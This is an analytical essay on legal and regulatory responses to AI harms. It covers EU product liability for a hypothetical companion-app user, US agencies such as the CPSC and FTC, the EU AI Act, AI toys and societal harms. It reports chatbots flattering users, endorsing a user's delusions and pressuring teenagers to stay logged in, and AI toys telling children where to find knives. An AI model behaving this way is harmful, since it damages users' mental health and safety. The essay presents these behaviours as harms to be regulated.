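Suppose a Berlin company launches a companion app in January 2027, using a model from an American developer. Lena, a freelance translator in Leipzig, talks to the app for two hours every evening. It tells her it loves her. When she says her neighbours are spying on her, it agrees and suggests how they might be doing it. In June, doctors admit her to hospital with a delusional disorder, and she cannot work for six months. She wants €25,000 for lost income and €15,000 for pain and suffering. Her health insurer can separately claim the cost of the hospital stay.

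Lena can sue both companies. Under the directive, the Berlin company, usually called a deployer in AI policy, is the manufacturer of the app, and the American developer is the manufacturer of a component. If both are liable, she can collect the full €40,000 from either. The developer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the app's design or from the Berlin company's instructions, for example if that company had told the model to declare its love to every user.

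If the American developer had offered the app directly, with no European company involved, Lena might find it harder to collect her money. The directive lets people sue a foreign manufacturer's importer or its authorised representative in the EU. If there is neither, they can sue a firm that stores or ships the manufacturer's goods. A chatbot that people open in a browser may have none of these. An app store could be liable if it led customers to think that it was the app's supplier and failed to identify a responsible company in the EU within a month of being asked.

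Lena has to prove that she was injured, that the app was defective, and that the defect caused the injury. Her diagnosis should be enough to prove the injury. The defect and causation are much harder to prove, because German courts normally require enough certainty to silence reasonable doubts, a higher standard than the American "more likely than not".

She can start with her own chat logs and the dates of her illness. If these make her claim plausible, the court must order the companies to disclose relevant evidence, such as safety tests, complaints from other users, and experiments on how to keep people talking. The court can also require them to compile new documents and to present technical material in a form she can understand. The order must be proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets. This could change litigation considerably in Germany, where claimants have traditionally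 had few ways to obtain the other side's documents.

The companies can ask for evidence too. They may want Lena's psychiatric records and perhaps her conversations with other chatbots. Some people with a good claim may therefore decide not to sue.

### What the court may presume

The directive uses rebuttable presumptions to help claimants who cannot get all the proof they need. The court must presume that the app was defective in any of these situations:

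- the defendant failed to disclose relevant evidence as ordered
- the app broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of harm Lena suffered
- an obvious malfunction caused the harm during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use

If the companies hand over their records, Lena cannot use the first ground. The second may not help her much yet, because there are few specific safety rules for companion apps and parts of the EU's AI Act are not in force. The recitals' example of an obvious malfunction is a glass bottle that explodes in normal use, and a court is unlikely to see months of increasingly strange conversation the same way.

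The directive has a separate presumption for causation. If Lena proves the defect and her illness is typical of that defect, the court must presume that the defect caused it. Judges are supposed to decide what is typical mainly by looking at similar cases. Existing reports of delusions among chatbot users describe such cases, but they don't show that chatbots typically cause the illness, so a judge might hesitate to apply the presumption.

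Her best chance is probably a broader presumption for complicated cases. It applies if, despite the companies' disclosures, she faces "excessive difficulties" in proving the defect, the causal link or both. She then only has to show that whichever of these she cannot prove is likely. The recitals mention machine learning as a source of such difficulties. She would not have to explain how the model works or why this makes her case hard to prove.

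The directive sets no probability threshold for "likely". Suppose 60 percent is enough, and the judge thinks there is a 60 percent chance that the app was defective and, if it was, a 60 percent chance that the defect made Lena ill. Under the usual German standard she would lose on both points. With the presumptions she can win, although the chance that a defect in the app made her ill is only 36 percent. Companies will understandably object to paying in such a case. The justification for making them pay is that they know far more about the product than she does and can use that knowledge to defend themselves.

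### How the companies could answer

The companies could first argue that the presumption does not apply. Complete chat logs and good test records might mean Lena's difficulties are not excessive, or the evidence might suggest the app probably played no part in her illness.

If the presumption applies, the companies can still rebut it. German courts usually require a party that challenges a legal presumption to prove the opposite, so raising doubts may not be enough. Records showing that Lena had the same delusions before she used the app would be strong evidence against causation. On defect, the companies could show that the app normally challenges delusional beliefs and that Lena deliberately disabled this safeguard. She might reply that the companies should have expected users to do that.

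They also have several defences even if the app was defective. A manufacturer normally escapes liability by showing that the defect probably arose after the product went on the market. This defence is unavailable if the defect came from software, or from a missing safety update, while the manufacturer still controlled the product. A manufacturer has control as long as it can supply updates. If an update in March made the app more flattering, as an update did with GPT-4o, the Berlin company could not escape liability by showing that the app had been safe in January.

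The state-of-knowledge defence protects a manufacturer if nobody could have discovered the defect with the most advanced knowledge available. What the company itself knew is irrelevant. The defence would be difficult to use here because researchers had published reports of chatbots endorsing delusions before the app's launch. It depends on whether the app's tendency to give such replies was discoverable, even if no one could have predicted a particular reply to Lena.

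This defence refers to what was known when the product went on the market "or" while the manufacturer controlled it, so a company might argue that it is enough for the danger to have been unknown at launch, even if it was discovered a month later. But the recital that explains the defence mentions only the period of control, which suggests that a company must keep up with research for as long as it runs the chatbot. Member states may remove the defence for particular types of product if the public interest justifies it. Hungary has limited its use for pharmaceuticals, according to Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive*, and a country could try to do the same for AI.

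The court may reduce Lena's compensation if she was partly at fault. If it found her a quarter to blame for ignoring clear advice to stop, she would receive €30,000 instead of €40,000. But the companies cannot use their terms of service to limit their liability to her. National law cannot cap it either. The old German law had a limit of €85 million for personal injuries from the same defect, and removing it could matter a great deal for a chatbot with millions of users.

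Lena has three years to sue from when she knew, or should have known, about the injury, the defect and the company responsible. A final deadline usually falls ten years after the product went on the market, or 25 years if the injury was slow to appear.

### Losses outside the directive

A few invented examples show where the limits lie.

| What happens | Covered? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| An AI agent destroys the only copies of a family's photographs | Yes | The data are private |
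| The agent destroys a freelancer's client files | No | The data are for professional use |
| The agent loses €20,000 of a customer's savings in bad trades | No | The loss is purely economic |
| A hiring system rejects an applicant because of her age | No | Discrimination alone does not count |
| A chatbot reveals a user's medical history | No | A breach of privacy alone does not count |
| A faulty AI system halts production at a factory | No | The factory's owner is a company |

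The directive excludes purely economic loss, which is especially important for AI agents because many of them will handle money. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) contrasts the directive with JPMorgan's terms, which leave customers to bear the losses its AI agent causes. Under the directive, a company that sells an agent under its own brand will be strictly liable if the agent injures someone, but not if the agent only loses their money.

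The directive would also not have helped the publisher in the Munich case or Hugging Face, because both are companies. They can still use other laws, such as contract, data protection and ordinary negligence, but without the directive's presumptions. The directive does not cover damage to society at large either, because no individual has suffered an injury they could claim for.

### Which products and which countries

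The new rules apply to products that companies first place on the EU market, or first put into service there, from 9 December 2026 onwards. Older products remain under the old law, even if they injure someone years later. The original text applied the rules to products placed on the market "after 9 December 2026", which would have left out that day. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Berichtigung der Richtlinie (EU) 2024/2853* (2026), a correction published in May, changed the date to 8 December.

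This is awkward for chatbots because companies keep changing them. If the Berlin company had launched its app in November 2026, Lena would have to show that a later "substantial modification" had turned it into a new product. Where safety law has no definition of its own, a change is substantial if it alters the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also makes the product more dangerous or dangerous in a new way. A new feature that let the app act as a romantic partner might qualify, but a small correction would not.

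Replacing the entire model probably creates a new product, but a company could argue that it had foreseen the replacement and that the new model was no more dangerous than the old one. The first disputes over well-known chatbots may therefore be about which law applies.

Many countries will miss the deadline. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* lists Hungary, Lithuania and Croatia as the three that had finished by about September. Another twelve, including Germany, Italy and the Netherlands, had prepared drafts. Seven more, including France, Ireland and Austria, had taken early steps, while Greece, Luxembourg, Malta, Portugal and Spain had made no known public progress (Drug and Device Law Blog, 2026).

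Germany is now also ready to apply the directive. Its parliament passed the new act on 8 October, and the government published it on 27 October. Januschewsky reported on 4 December that Austria had a ministry draft but that its government had not yet sent a bill to parliament.

Someone injured in a country that is late in writing the directive into national law cannot sue a company under the directive itself, because directives do not create obligations between private parties. National courts must interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as that law's wording permits, and the injured person may have a claim against the state for the delay. A user in Madrid could therefore have a much harder case than Lena over the same app.

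Even countries that meet the deadline may apply the rules differently. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) warns of "material divergence in interpretation and application". For example, courts in different countries could easily disagree about when a claimant's difficulties are excessive.

### The withdrawn AI Liability Directive

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a second law, the AI Liability Directive, to cover some of the harms that product liability leaves out by helping people who sued under national negligence law. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems. If a claimant proved that a company had breached a relevant duty of care, the court could in some cases have presumed that the breach caused the AI's harmful output.

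Suppose a bank carelessly uses an AI system that rejects loan applicants because of their ethnic origin. The Product Liability Directive does not help the applicants, because the bank did not make the system and they have suffered no physical injury. They can sue the bank under other laws, but they may struggle to show how its carelessness affected the system's decisions. The AI Liability Directive would have made that easier to prove, without making anyone strictly liable. It could also have helped companies that suffered losses.

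The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025, saying it saw no prospect of agreement. The withdrawal was also part of a campaign to simplify EU law and make European companies more competitive. Claimants whose cases fall outside product liability now depend on 27 national systems, with no common rules to help them prove a case about AI.

The argument resumed after this summer's attack on Hugging Face. In a European Parliament debate on 22 October, the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). The Green politician Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, whose manufacturer has to pay for the damage. The centre-right politician Arba Kokalari replied that the AI Act already gave the EU a full set of rules.

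Neither of the last two arguments quite addresses the gap. The Product Liability Directive already applies if an AI system injures someone as an exploding charger might. The case for another law is stronger for careless deployers, financial losses and harm to companies. Kokalari's argument has a different weakness, which is that the AI Act mainly imposes duties on companies and lets authorities punish violations, without giving victims a general right to compensation.

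Van Sparrentak also wants a new law to cover the testing and development of AI. In *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*, Jahangir (2026) discusses the same gap with Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute and Brando Benifei, a Socialist member of the European Parliament. The Product Liability Directive may cover some systems that a company builds for its own use, because the first commercial use of an unsold product in the EU can count as putting it into service. But it probably would not cover a system still being tested in an American laboratory.

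### Does the directive prove that the product framing works?

Supporters of the product framing can fairly cite the directive as proof that a legislature can classify software as a product with a workable definition. The directive also addresses the difficulty of proving a claim about a complex system. In the United States, a claimant with a good case may lose because a company's model is too complicated to explain. Under the directive, a court has to consider whether to relax the burden of proof in such a case.

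It is much less certain that the directive will work well in practice. No court has yet decided an AI case under it, and none could have before the new laws took effect. Nicolas (2026) points out in *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* that German courts will have to work out when a software error entitles someone to compensation. They will also have to decide how safe a companion chatbot should be. If they set the safety standard too high, companies may withdraw useful services. If they interpret "likely" or "excessive difficulties" strictly, people like Lena will seldom win.

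The directive is also weak evidence that the same approach would succeed in the United States. European companies can invoke freedom of expression, but European courts are generally more willing than American ones to balance it against other interests. Even if an American legislature copied the directive's definition of a product and its presumptions almost word for word, a chatbot company could still challenge the law under the First Amendment.

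Better evidence will take years. Member states must publish final judgments from their appeal courts and highest courts, and the Commission will collect them in a public database, which won't include settlements. The Commission must evaluate the directive by 9 December 2030, including its costs and benefits and whether companies can get insurance. A case like Lena's, filed in late 2027, might not have reached a final judgment by then.

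## What product safety agencies can do about AI

A lawsuit like Lena's takes years and mainly benefits one person. A safety agency can act for every user at once, and for some goods it can act before anybody buys them. Opponents of new AI laws often argue that the existing agencies are therefore enough. That argument is reasonable for cars, medical devices and false advertising, but weak for a general chatbot in a browser, because no American agency has to approve one before release, and the agency that regulates most household goods has ruled out acting on psychological harm.

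### Is a chatbot a consumer product?

The U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) has power only over consumer products. The *Consumer Product Safety Act* (1972) defines these as "any article" that companies make or distribute for consumers to use at home, at school, in recreation or elsewhere. Being free wouldn't exclude a chatbot, because the definition includes articles for a consumer's personal use or enjoyment. But "article" usually means a physical object, so the Act probably doesn't cover a chatbot that people open in a browser. It probably does cover the software in a talking doll, because component parts count too. The CPSC has never recalled a chatbot that people open in a browser.

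A company that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must tell the CPSC within 24 hours. The CPSC can then order it to warn the public and to repair, replace or refund the product, but only after a formal hearing. Companies usually agree to a recall before that. NYPIRG's *Toyland Report 2025* (2025), from a New York consumer group, describes virtually all recalls as voluntary. The CPSC can also write mandatory safety standards, but it must rely on the industry's own standard if that standard would reduce the risk enough and most companies follow it.

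In January 2026 three Democratic senators wrote to the CPSC to ask how it would protect children from AI toys, which they suggested could disrupt children's understanding of healthy relationships (*Playtime with AI*, 2026). Conventus Law reports that the CPSC's acting chairman, Peter Feldman, replied within a month that the agency was neither equipped nor authorised to evaluate psychological harm. In a speech to the toy industry, he added that the CPSC is "not a content regulator" and that physical harm falls outside its remit unless a product's physical characteristics or operation directly cause it (*Acting Chairman Peter A. Feldman of the U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission*, 2026).

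The statute gives him less support than he suggests. It defines a risk of injury as a risk of "death, personal injury, or serious or frequent illness", without using the word "physical". A psychotic disorder is a serious illness, and if a toy's main function is conversation, then conversation seems to be part of its operation. A future commission could adopt this broader reading, but companies would challenge it, and since 2024 federal judges have not had to defer to an agency's interpretation of an unclear law.

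Feldman also said the CPSC's data contained no evidence that AI in toys had injured a child. Much of that data comes from hospital emergency departments, which are good at recording burns and broken bones, but a doctor treating a distressed child may have no reason to ask about AI toys. In Britain, the Office for Product Safety and Standards' *Update on OPSS Artificial Intelligence (AI) Research* (2024) similarly found little evidence of concrete harm from AI in consumer products, but the research ended in September 2024, before most of the widely reported chatbot cases.

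The CPSC once took more interest in AI, making it a priority for the 2021 fiscal year. *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning In Consumer Products*, by the agency's staff, proposed a way to evaluate the technology, but the commissioners had not reviewed or accepted the proposal when the staff released it. Feldman now wants the toy industry to write the standards for AI toys.

### The CPSC's staff, budget and independence

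Even with a broader reading of the law, the CPSC would have few people to apply it. Its headcount fell from 525 to 445 in fiscal year 2025, according to the CPSC Office of Inspector General's *Management and Performance Challenges for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025). Support staff fell by more than 20 percent, and field and laboratory staff by about 8 percent. The inspector general also praised the new leadership for dealing with management problems that its predecessors had left alone for years.

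The CPSC's last full appropriation was about $151 million for fiscal year 2024, according to Mondaq's *CPSC Notification Requirements, Recalls and Recent Enforcement Actions*. For 2027 it has requested $135 million and 459 staff. The National Consumers League (2026), which opposes the cuts, notes that the administration also wants to move the CPSC's work into the health department.

The agency's independence has weakened too. Under the 1972 Act, the president may remove a commissioner only for neglect of duty or malfeasance. President Trump still removed three Democratic commissioners in May 2025, and a judge reinstated them. In June 2026 the Supreme Court allowed the president to fire members of the Federal Trade Commission at will, and in September an appeals court upheld the CPSC firings. The judge closed the case on 30 November, according to Bicycle Retailer and Industry News' *Fired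 CPSC commissioners' case officially closed by judge* (2026). A president who dislikes an agency's approach to AI can now replace its commissioners.

On 8 September, the CPSC regained the quorum it needs for formal votes when a second new commissioner joined Feldman, according to its *U.S. Consumer Product Safety Commission Welcomes Commissioners Sessions and Lorenze* (2026). It can now adopt new rules again, but its record on ordinary goods suggests that a rule for AI would take a long time to adopt. In 2014 it proposed a standard to stop off-road vehicles rolling over. It withdrew the proposal in 2025 without having finished the standard, along with a proposal for table saws that its own staff expected to prevent or reduce about 49,000 injuries a year. Feldman describes such withdrawals as a return to the agency's core mission.

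He also points to a record 542 recalls and safety warnings in 2025. Recalls that year covered 26 million products, compared with 41 million in the 2024 fiscal year, when the CPSC counted 333 recalls. The counts of 542 and 333 are not strictly comparable, because the first includes warnings, which the agency can issue without the seller's cooperation. Neither count is a good measure of safety, since one recall can cover a few hundred scooters or several million bottles.

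### The Federal Trade Commission

Like the state attorneys general, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act without showing that a chatbot is a product. Its power over unfair or deceptive practices covers almost any business. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something that matters to their decision. For a practice to be unfair, it must meet three conditions:

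- it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers
- consumers cannot reasonably avoid the injury themselves
- benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh the injury

If a companion app tells lonely teenagers it will be hurt when they log off, the FTC could argue that a 14-year-old cannot reasonably avoid this kind of pressure, and that the app would be just as entertaining without it. Substantial injury is harder to show. Under a policy the FTC adopted in 1980, emotional harm alone will not ordinarily make a practice unfair, so the FTC would want evidence of something more, such as self-harm, illness or money spent. But it does not have to wait for a child to be hurt, because a likely injury is enough.

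The third condition resembles the risk-utility test, so the FTC would have to consider what users would lose if the app changed.

The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first violation of these general rules. It can order the company to change its conduct, then seek penalties if the company breaks the order. These orders can be drastic, as in 2021, when the FTC made Everalbum, a photo app company, delete facial recognition models the company had trained on users' photos without proper consent. Some narrower laws let the FTC seek penalties immediately, including the one that protects the personal data of children under 13.

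The FTC's willingness to bring such cases varies with its leadership. In 2024 it barred the AI writing service Rytr from offering a tool that could produce fake customer reviews. A year later, under new leadership, it cancelled the order, calling it an unjustified burden on AI innovation.

In September 2025 the FTC began an inquiry into companion chatbots. It asked seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and Character Technologies, how they make money from users' attention, develop characters and limit harm to children. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* required answers within 45 days. But the FTC used its power to conduct studies without a specific law enforcement purpose, and these can take years. A similar study of social media companies began in December 2020, and the FTC published its report in September 2024.

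A second inquiry could lead more directly to enforcement. On 30 September 2026 the FTC confirmed it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* (2026) reported that officials had opened the investigation in the summer and were examining whether the companies had broken consumer protection law. ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) called it a broad inquiry into the safety of AI systems. Ruberry's *US watchdog to investigate AI labs for potential consumer harms* (2026) noted that the investigation became public a day after technology leaders signed a self-regulatory accord at the White House. The FTC has not said which practices it suspects.

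The FTC is larger than the CPSC, but it also has to police mergers, fraud and privacy across most of the economy. It requested about $384 million and 1,100 staff for the 2026 fiscal year. It cannot license chatbots or require tests before their release, except in an order against a particular company.

### Cars and medical devices

Two other American agencies already deal with software that changes after sale. Carmakers certify their own vehicles without approval from the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, but the agency can order a recall if a vehicle breaks a federal standard or has a safety defect, including one in its software. In December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars because its Autopilot system did too little to keep drivers attentive. It sent the cars new software over the internet. Four months later, after more crashes involving updated cars, the agency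 opened an inquiry into whether the update was good enough.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a disease. Companies need the FDA's permission before they sell riskier devices. They normally need permission again for a significant change, which would be impractical for an AI system retrained every few months. A company can therefore submit a plan that describes the changes it expects to make and how it will test them. If the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, but a change outside the plan still needs review.

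Both agencies have an easier task than a regulator of general chatbots would, because they know what the product is for. The FDA can compare the results of a stroke-detection tool with the diagnoses of experienced doctors. People use a general chatbot for help with homework, recipes and grief, and no single test covers all these uses. Its developer can usually stay outside the FDA's rules by not marketing it as a treatment, even if many people use it as a therapist.

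### The EU's AI Act as product safety law

The EU has extended product safety law to AI systems that are not part of a physical product, which no American agency can do. Its AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses the same method as its laws on lifts and machinery. Legislators set general requirements, standards bodies work out the technical details, and companies check their products before selling them.

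The heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which come in two groups. The first is AI used for listed purposes, such as hiring, credit scoring and marking exams. The second is AI that is part of a product already covered by EU safety law, such as a medical device, if the AI affects safety and the product needs an outside inspection.

A company that sells software for ranking job applicants, for example, must assess the risks, check its training data, keep records, and design the software so that a person can oversee it. It must then carry out a conformity assessment, which companies may do themselves for most of the listed purposes, including hiring. It signs a declaration that the software complies, adds the CE mark (also found on phone chargers), and registers the software in an EU database. If it later makes a substantial change that the original assessment did not cover, it must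 repeat the process. An AI system inside a medical device goes through the device's usual assessment, which often involves an outside body.

National market surveillance authorities check products already on sale. They can demand documents, test a system, and order the company to correct, withdraw or recall it. Fines for breaching the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

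Most of this has not taken effect yet. The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026 for the listed purposes and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. The technical standards weren't ready, so in 2026 the EU postponed the dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The delay gives companies more time to learn what they must do, but it leaves job applicants without the promised protection for another 16 months.

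Ordinary companion chatbots are not on the AI Act's high-risk list, so the Act does not require them to have a conformity assessment or a CE mark. Their providers must make sure that users know they are talking to an AI system. Since February 2025, the Act has also banned systems that manipulate people, or exploit a child's vulnerability, in ways that cause or are likely to cause significant harm. A regulator could use this ban against the worst companion apps, but it would have to prove much of what a claimant like Lena would have to prove. Developers of general-purpose models have separate duties under the Act, and additional ones if their models pose systemic risk.

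### Safety nets in the EU and Britain

The EU's General Product Safety Regulation, which has applied since December 2024, covers consumer goods where more specific safety laws do not. Companies may sell only safe products, and must consider a product's cybersecurity and its ability to learn and change. The Regulation's introductory notes count mental health as part of health, so European authorities have a better basis than the CPSC for acting on psychological harm.

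Whether the Regulation covers a chatbot without a device is less clear. The Regulation defines a product as an "item" and does not mention software. A regulator could argue that an app is an item, since the definition does not require anything tangible, but a company could reply that legislators would have named software if they had wanted to include it, as they did in the Product Liability Directive.

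Britain has settled the same question in the companies' favour. Its Product Regulation and Metrology Act 2025 lets ministers write new safety rules only for tangible products, so they could use it to regulate a talking toy. MPs and peers called in November 2026 for safety tests on chatbots, but ministers cannot use this Act to require them for a chatbot in a browser.

### The same chatbot in a teddy bear and a browser

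In November 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, published tests of several AI toys. The worst results came from Kumma, a $99 teddy bear made by FoloToy and running on OpenAI's GPT-4o. Kumma told the researchers where to find knives and matches, explained how to light a match, and discussed sexual practices in detail. FoloToy stopped selling the bear and OpenAI cut off FoloToy's access to its models, though no regulator had ordered either step. FoloToy resumed sales within weeks, after saying it had reviewed its safeguards.

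Suppose a company puts the same chatbot in a toy bear and on a free website for children. American law requires an accredited laboratory to test the bear before sale, because it is a toy for children aged 12 or under, but it doesn't require any test of the website. The laboratory checks, for example, whether the bear's eyes come off, whether its fur burns too easily and whether a child can reach the battery. It doesn't have to check what the bear says.

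Suppose a seven-year-old follows the chatbot's instructions, lights a match and burns her hand. If she was using the bear, the company may have to report the injury to the CPSC, which could seek a recall. The company could argue that the bear's words, not its physical operation, led to the burn, but the CPSC would find the case hard to ignore. If she was using the website, the CPSC probably has no power to act, even though the instructions and the injury are the same. The FTC could investigate both versions, especially if the company had advertised them as safe for children.

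| Law | The bear | The website |
|---|---|---|
| US Consumer Product Safety Act | Covered, but the CPSC acts only on physical injury | Probably not covered |
| US ban on unfair and deceptive practices | Covered | Covered |
| EU toy safety law | Covered | Not covered |
| EU General Product Safety Regulation | Fills gaps in toy law | Uncertain |
| EU AI Act | Must disclose that it is AI; may be high-risk | Must disclose that it is AI; not usually high-risk |
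| UK Product Regulation and Metrology Act | Ministers can set rules | Ministers cannot set rules |

How the AI Act treats the bear depends on whether the chatbot counts as affecting the toy's safety and whether the toy needs an outside inspection. Many toys don't need one. A new EU toy law will require manufacturers to consider children's mental health as well, but it doesn't apply until August 2030.

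Agencies have sensible reasons to treat a talking teddy bear more strictly than a website. Its users are younger, it looks like a friend, and parents may not hear what it says. But these are reasons to protect young children, and they would apply equally to a website designed for seven-year-olds.

A year after the Kumma tests, the same consumer group tested seven more AI toys. A $120 stuffed panda gave "a detailed 10-point list" of places to find knives, according to Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026). The safety filters in the panda and in a toy rabbit became less reliable as conversations went on. A laboratory that asked each toy ten questions might therefore pass both toys. A useful test would need to include long conversations, and the manufacturer would have to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed.

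Shops and state legislators have again acted faster than the CPSC. toynews-online.biz's *Cute Companions or Hidden Hazards?* (2026) reports that Amazon, Walmart and Macy's moved to pull two of the tested toys, and that California will pause sales of chatbot toys for children under 16 from 1 January. A bill proposed in Maryland in February would have required a child safety assessment before sale, with penalties of up to $50,000 per violation.

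### How many recalled products come back

Product safety regulation has had some large successes. The National Consumers League credits the CPSC with helping to reduce child poisonings by 80 percent between 1972 and 2020, and crib deaths fell by about as much between 1973 and 2018. Medicine and parents' habits also changed over those decades, so the agency can't claim all of the improvement. But child-resistant caps and rules on the gaps between crib bars prevent injuries without anyone having to notice a warning.

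Recalls work much less well. At a 2017 workshop, the CPSC reported that companies had corrected about 65 percent of recalled products overall, but only 6 percent of those already in consumers' hands. The overall rate is much higher because companies can easily take back stock from their own warehouses and from shops.

Suppose a manufacturer recalls 100,000 dangerous heaters, of which 60,000 are unsold and 40,000 are in people's homes. It recovers all the unsold heaters and 6 percent of the others, or 2,400. It can report that it has dealt with 62 percent of the heaters, yet up to 37,600 are still in people's homes, depending on how many owners threw away a cheap product without telling anyone.

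The main problem with recalls is that manufacturers often don't know who bought their products. In the CPSC's figures, about 50 percent of recalled products were corrected when companies contacted buyers directly. Car manufacturers, who can write to registered owners, typically repair about two-thirds of recalled vehicles. The EU's General Product Safety Regulation now requires companies to contact every affected customer they can identify. It also bars words such as "voluntary" or "precautionary" from recall notices because they make the danger sound smaller.

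A company that runs a chatbot on its own servers can carry out a recall much more effectively. When OpenAI withdrew the flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025, the withdrawal took a few days and users did not have to return anything. That makes recall one of the more promising parts of product law for AI, provided someone checks whether the replacement is safer, as the road safety agency did with Tesla.

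But users may not want the replacement. In a European Commission survey, about a third of consumers who had seen a recall notice kept using the product. People can be more attached to a chatbot than to a heater. When OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in August 2025, so many people complained about losing the older model that the company restored it for paying customers within days.

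## Harms to society that no injured user can claim for

Suppose a town's newspaper closes because its readers now get their news from half a dozen AI assistants. Nobody reports on the council any more, and within a few years most of its contracts go to friends of the mayor. The assistants' summaries were accurate and their users liked them. The newspaper may have a copyright or competition claim for its lost business, but the residents have no claim. Product liability law requires a defective product, an injured person and a causal link between the two, and the residents have none of these.

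Critics of the product framing think many of AI's most serious harms are harms to society that no injured user can claim for. A harm spread across many products and people can be very large even if every product passes its tests and nobody has grounds to sue.

### Individual, collective and societal harm

In *Beyond the individual*, Smuha (2021) distinguishes three kinds of harm. Her main example is a facial recognition system that is biased against people of colour. If the police stop a man because the system has misidentified him, he suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the total of such harms to all the people of colour whom the system scans. Societal harm is damage to an interest that everybody shares, including a white resident who has never passed one of the cameras. In this case, the interest is living in a society that treats its citizens equally.

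Courts can deal with collective harm by adding up individual claims. With societal harm there may be no claims to add.

Even people who have a claim often don't bring it. Smuha points out that they may not know an AI system affected them, or may have lost too little to justify the cost of suing. They may also have agreed to the practice in return for a service they wanted, even though the company can use their data to target other people. Causation is also hard to prove, because societal harm tends to appear years later and to have many contributors. In the town, the contributors included six AI companies and several thousand readers.

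An experiment on Facebook shows how an effect can be large in total but almost impossible to prove in any one case. *Collective Societal Risks* (2026), by Kommerskollegium, Sweden's National Board of Trade, cites the experiment as evidence that algorithms can change behaviour offline. On the day of the 2010 congressional elections, researchers showed about 60 million American users a message encouraging them to vote. They estimated that the message produced 340,000 extra votes, or about one for every 180 people who saw it. Higher turnout is not a harm, but a company that showed such a message only to one party's supporters could tip a close election, and no voter could prove that the message had changed whether they voted.

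Smuha counts damage as harm only if it is wrongful. Damage from secretly manipulating an election clearly qualifies, but it is much less clear that six companies wronged a town by offering a service its residents preferred to their newspaper.

### The comparison with smartphones

Leicht similarly argues that if smartphones and social media have damaged teenagers' mental health, the damage came from their gradual spread. Nobody could reasonably have called the first iPhone defective, and no later phone or app made the decisive difference. He expects AI companions, therapists and advisers to change society in the same cumulative way.

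Suppose ten companion apps each take six minutes a day from the time a teenager spends with friends, for a total of an hour. A court applying the risk-utility test would compare one app with a safer version of it. The safer version would give back six minutes at most, and might give back none if the teenager spent longer on the other nine apps.

Leicht writes "if" because researchers disagree about the effect of phones. Jonathan Haidt's *The Anxious Generation* (2024) blames phones and social media for much of the rise in teenage anxiety and depression since the early 2010s. But when Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski analysed data on more than 350,000 adolescents in 2019, they found that digital technology use explained at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. In 2023 the US National Academies reviewed the research and concluded that it did not show that social media had changed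 adolescents' health across the population.

The best evidence for Haidt's view may be a 2022 study by Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin. Facebook reached American colleges at different times between 2004 and 2006, and students' mental health got worse after it arrived. This is stronger evidence of causation than a correlation, but the study covers college students using an early version of Facebook on computers.

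Studies that compare heavy users with light users can also miss part of the harm. If phones have changed how all teenagers spend time together, light users suffer too. Leonardo Bursztyn and colleagues found a sign of such an effect in 2023. On average, college students wanted $59 to give up TikTok for four weeks while other students kept it, but they would have paid $28 for everyone, including themselves, to give it up. They valued having TikTok only because other people had it. A test of whether a product satisfies its users would miss this.

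Leicht goes too far when he says that stricter product regulation would have done nothing about the phones. The jury in *K.G.M. v. Meta* held two companies responsible for particular features. A safety agency can also set one rule for a whole category of products, as it did for the gaps between crib bars. A rule against companion apps declaring love to children would apply to all ten apps at once. But it would not help much if the real problem was that teenagers had replaced their friends with apps, even if every app followed the rule.

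### Why "normal technology" does not mean consumer protection

If AI is a normal technology, it may seem to follow that ordinary consumer law is enough. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points the other way. It lists large systemic risks that go beyond the immediate effects of any one AI system:

- entrenched bias and discrimination
- heavy job losses in some occupations, and worse conditions for workers
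- greater inequality and concentration of power
- loss of social trust, polluted information and a weaker free press
- democratic decline, mass surveillance and support for authoritarian rule

"AI as Normal Technology" argues that if AI is a normal technology, systemic risks are "far more important than the catastrophic ones", because people and organisations will use AI to pursue their own interests and so amplify weaknesses that society already has. It compares this to the Industrial Revolution, which brought harsh working conditions and inequality. Safer looms would have prevented some injuries without raising wages or shortening the working day.

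A government that accepted their view and passed only a product liability law would therefore neglect the risks they consider most important. Resilience suits those risks better because it does not depend on finding somebody to blame. They want to protect the free press and fair labour markets whatever the source of the threat. In the town, that could mean public money for local reporting, without anyone having to prove why the newspaper closed.

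### Safe products in an unsafe system

Some engineers have a different objection to the product standards that support the EU's AI Act. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (Dobbe, 2025) applies ideas from system safety, a discipline that has studied accidents involving software for decades. The discipline's central idea is that safety is a property of a whole system, including the people who use the software, their instructions and the organisation around them, so an inspector cannot judge it by examining an AI model in isolation.

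Dobbe warns against confusing safety with reliability. A weather model used in aviation can be wrong without putting anyone in danger, because pilots get new measurements during the flight and train for sudden changes. An extremely accurate facial recognition system can help a government persecute a minority, and greater accuracy makes that harm worse.

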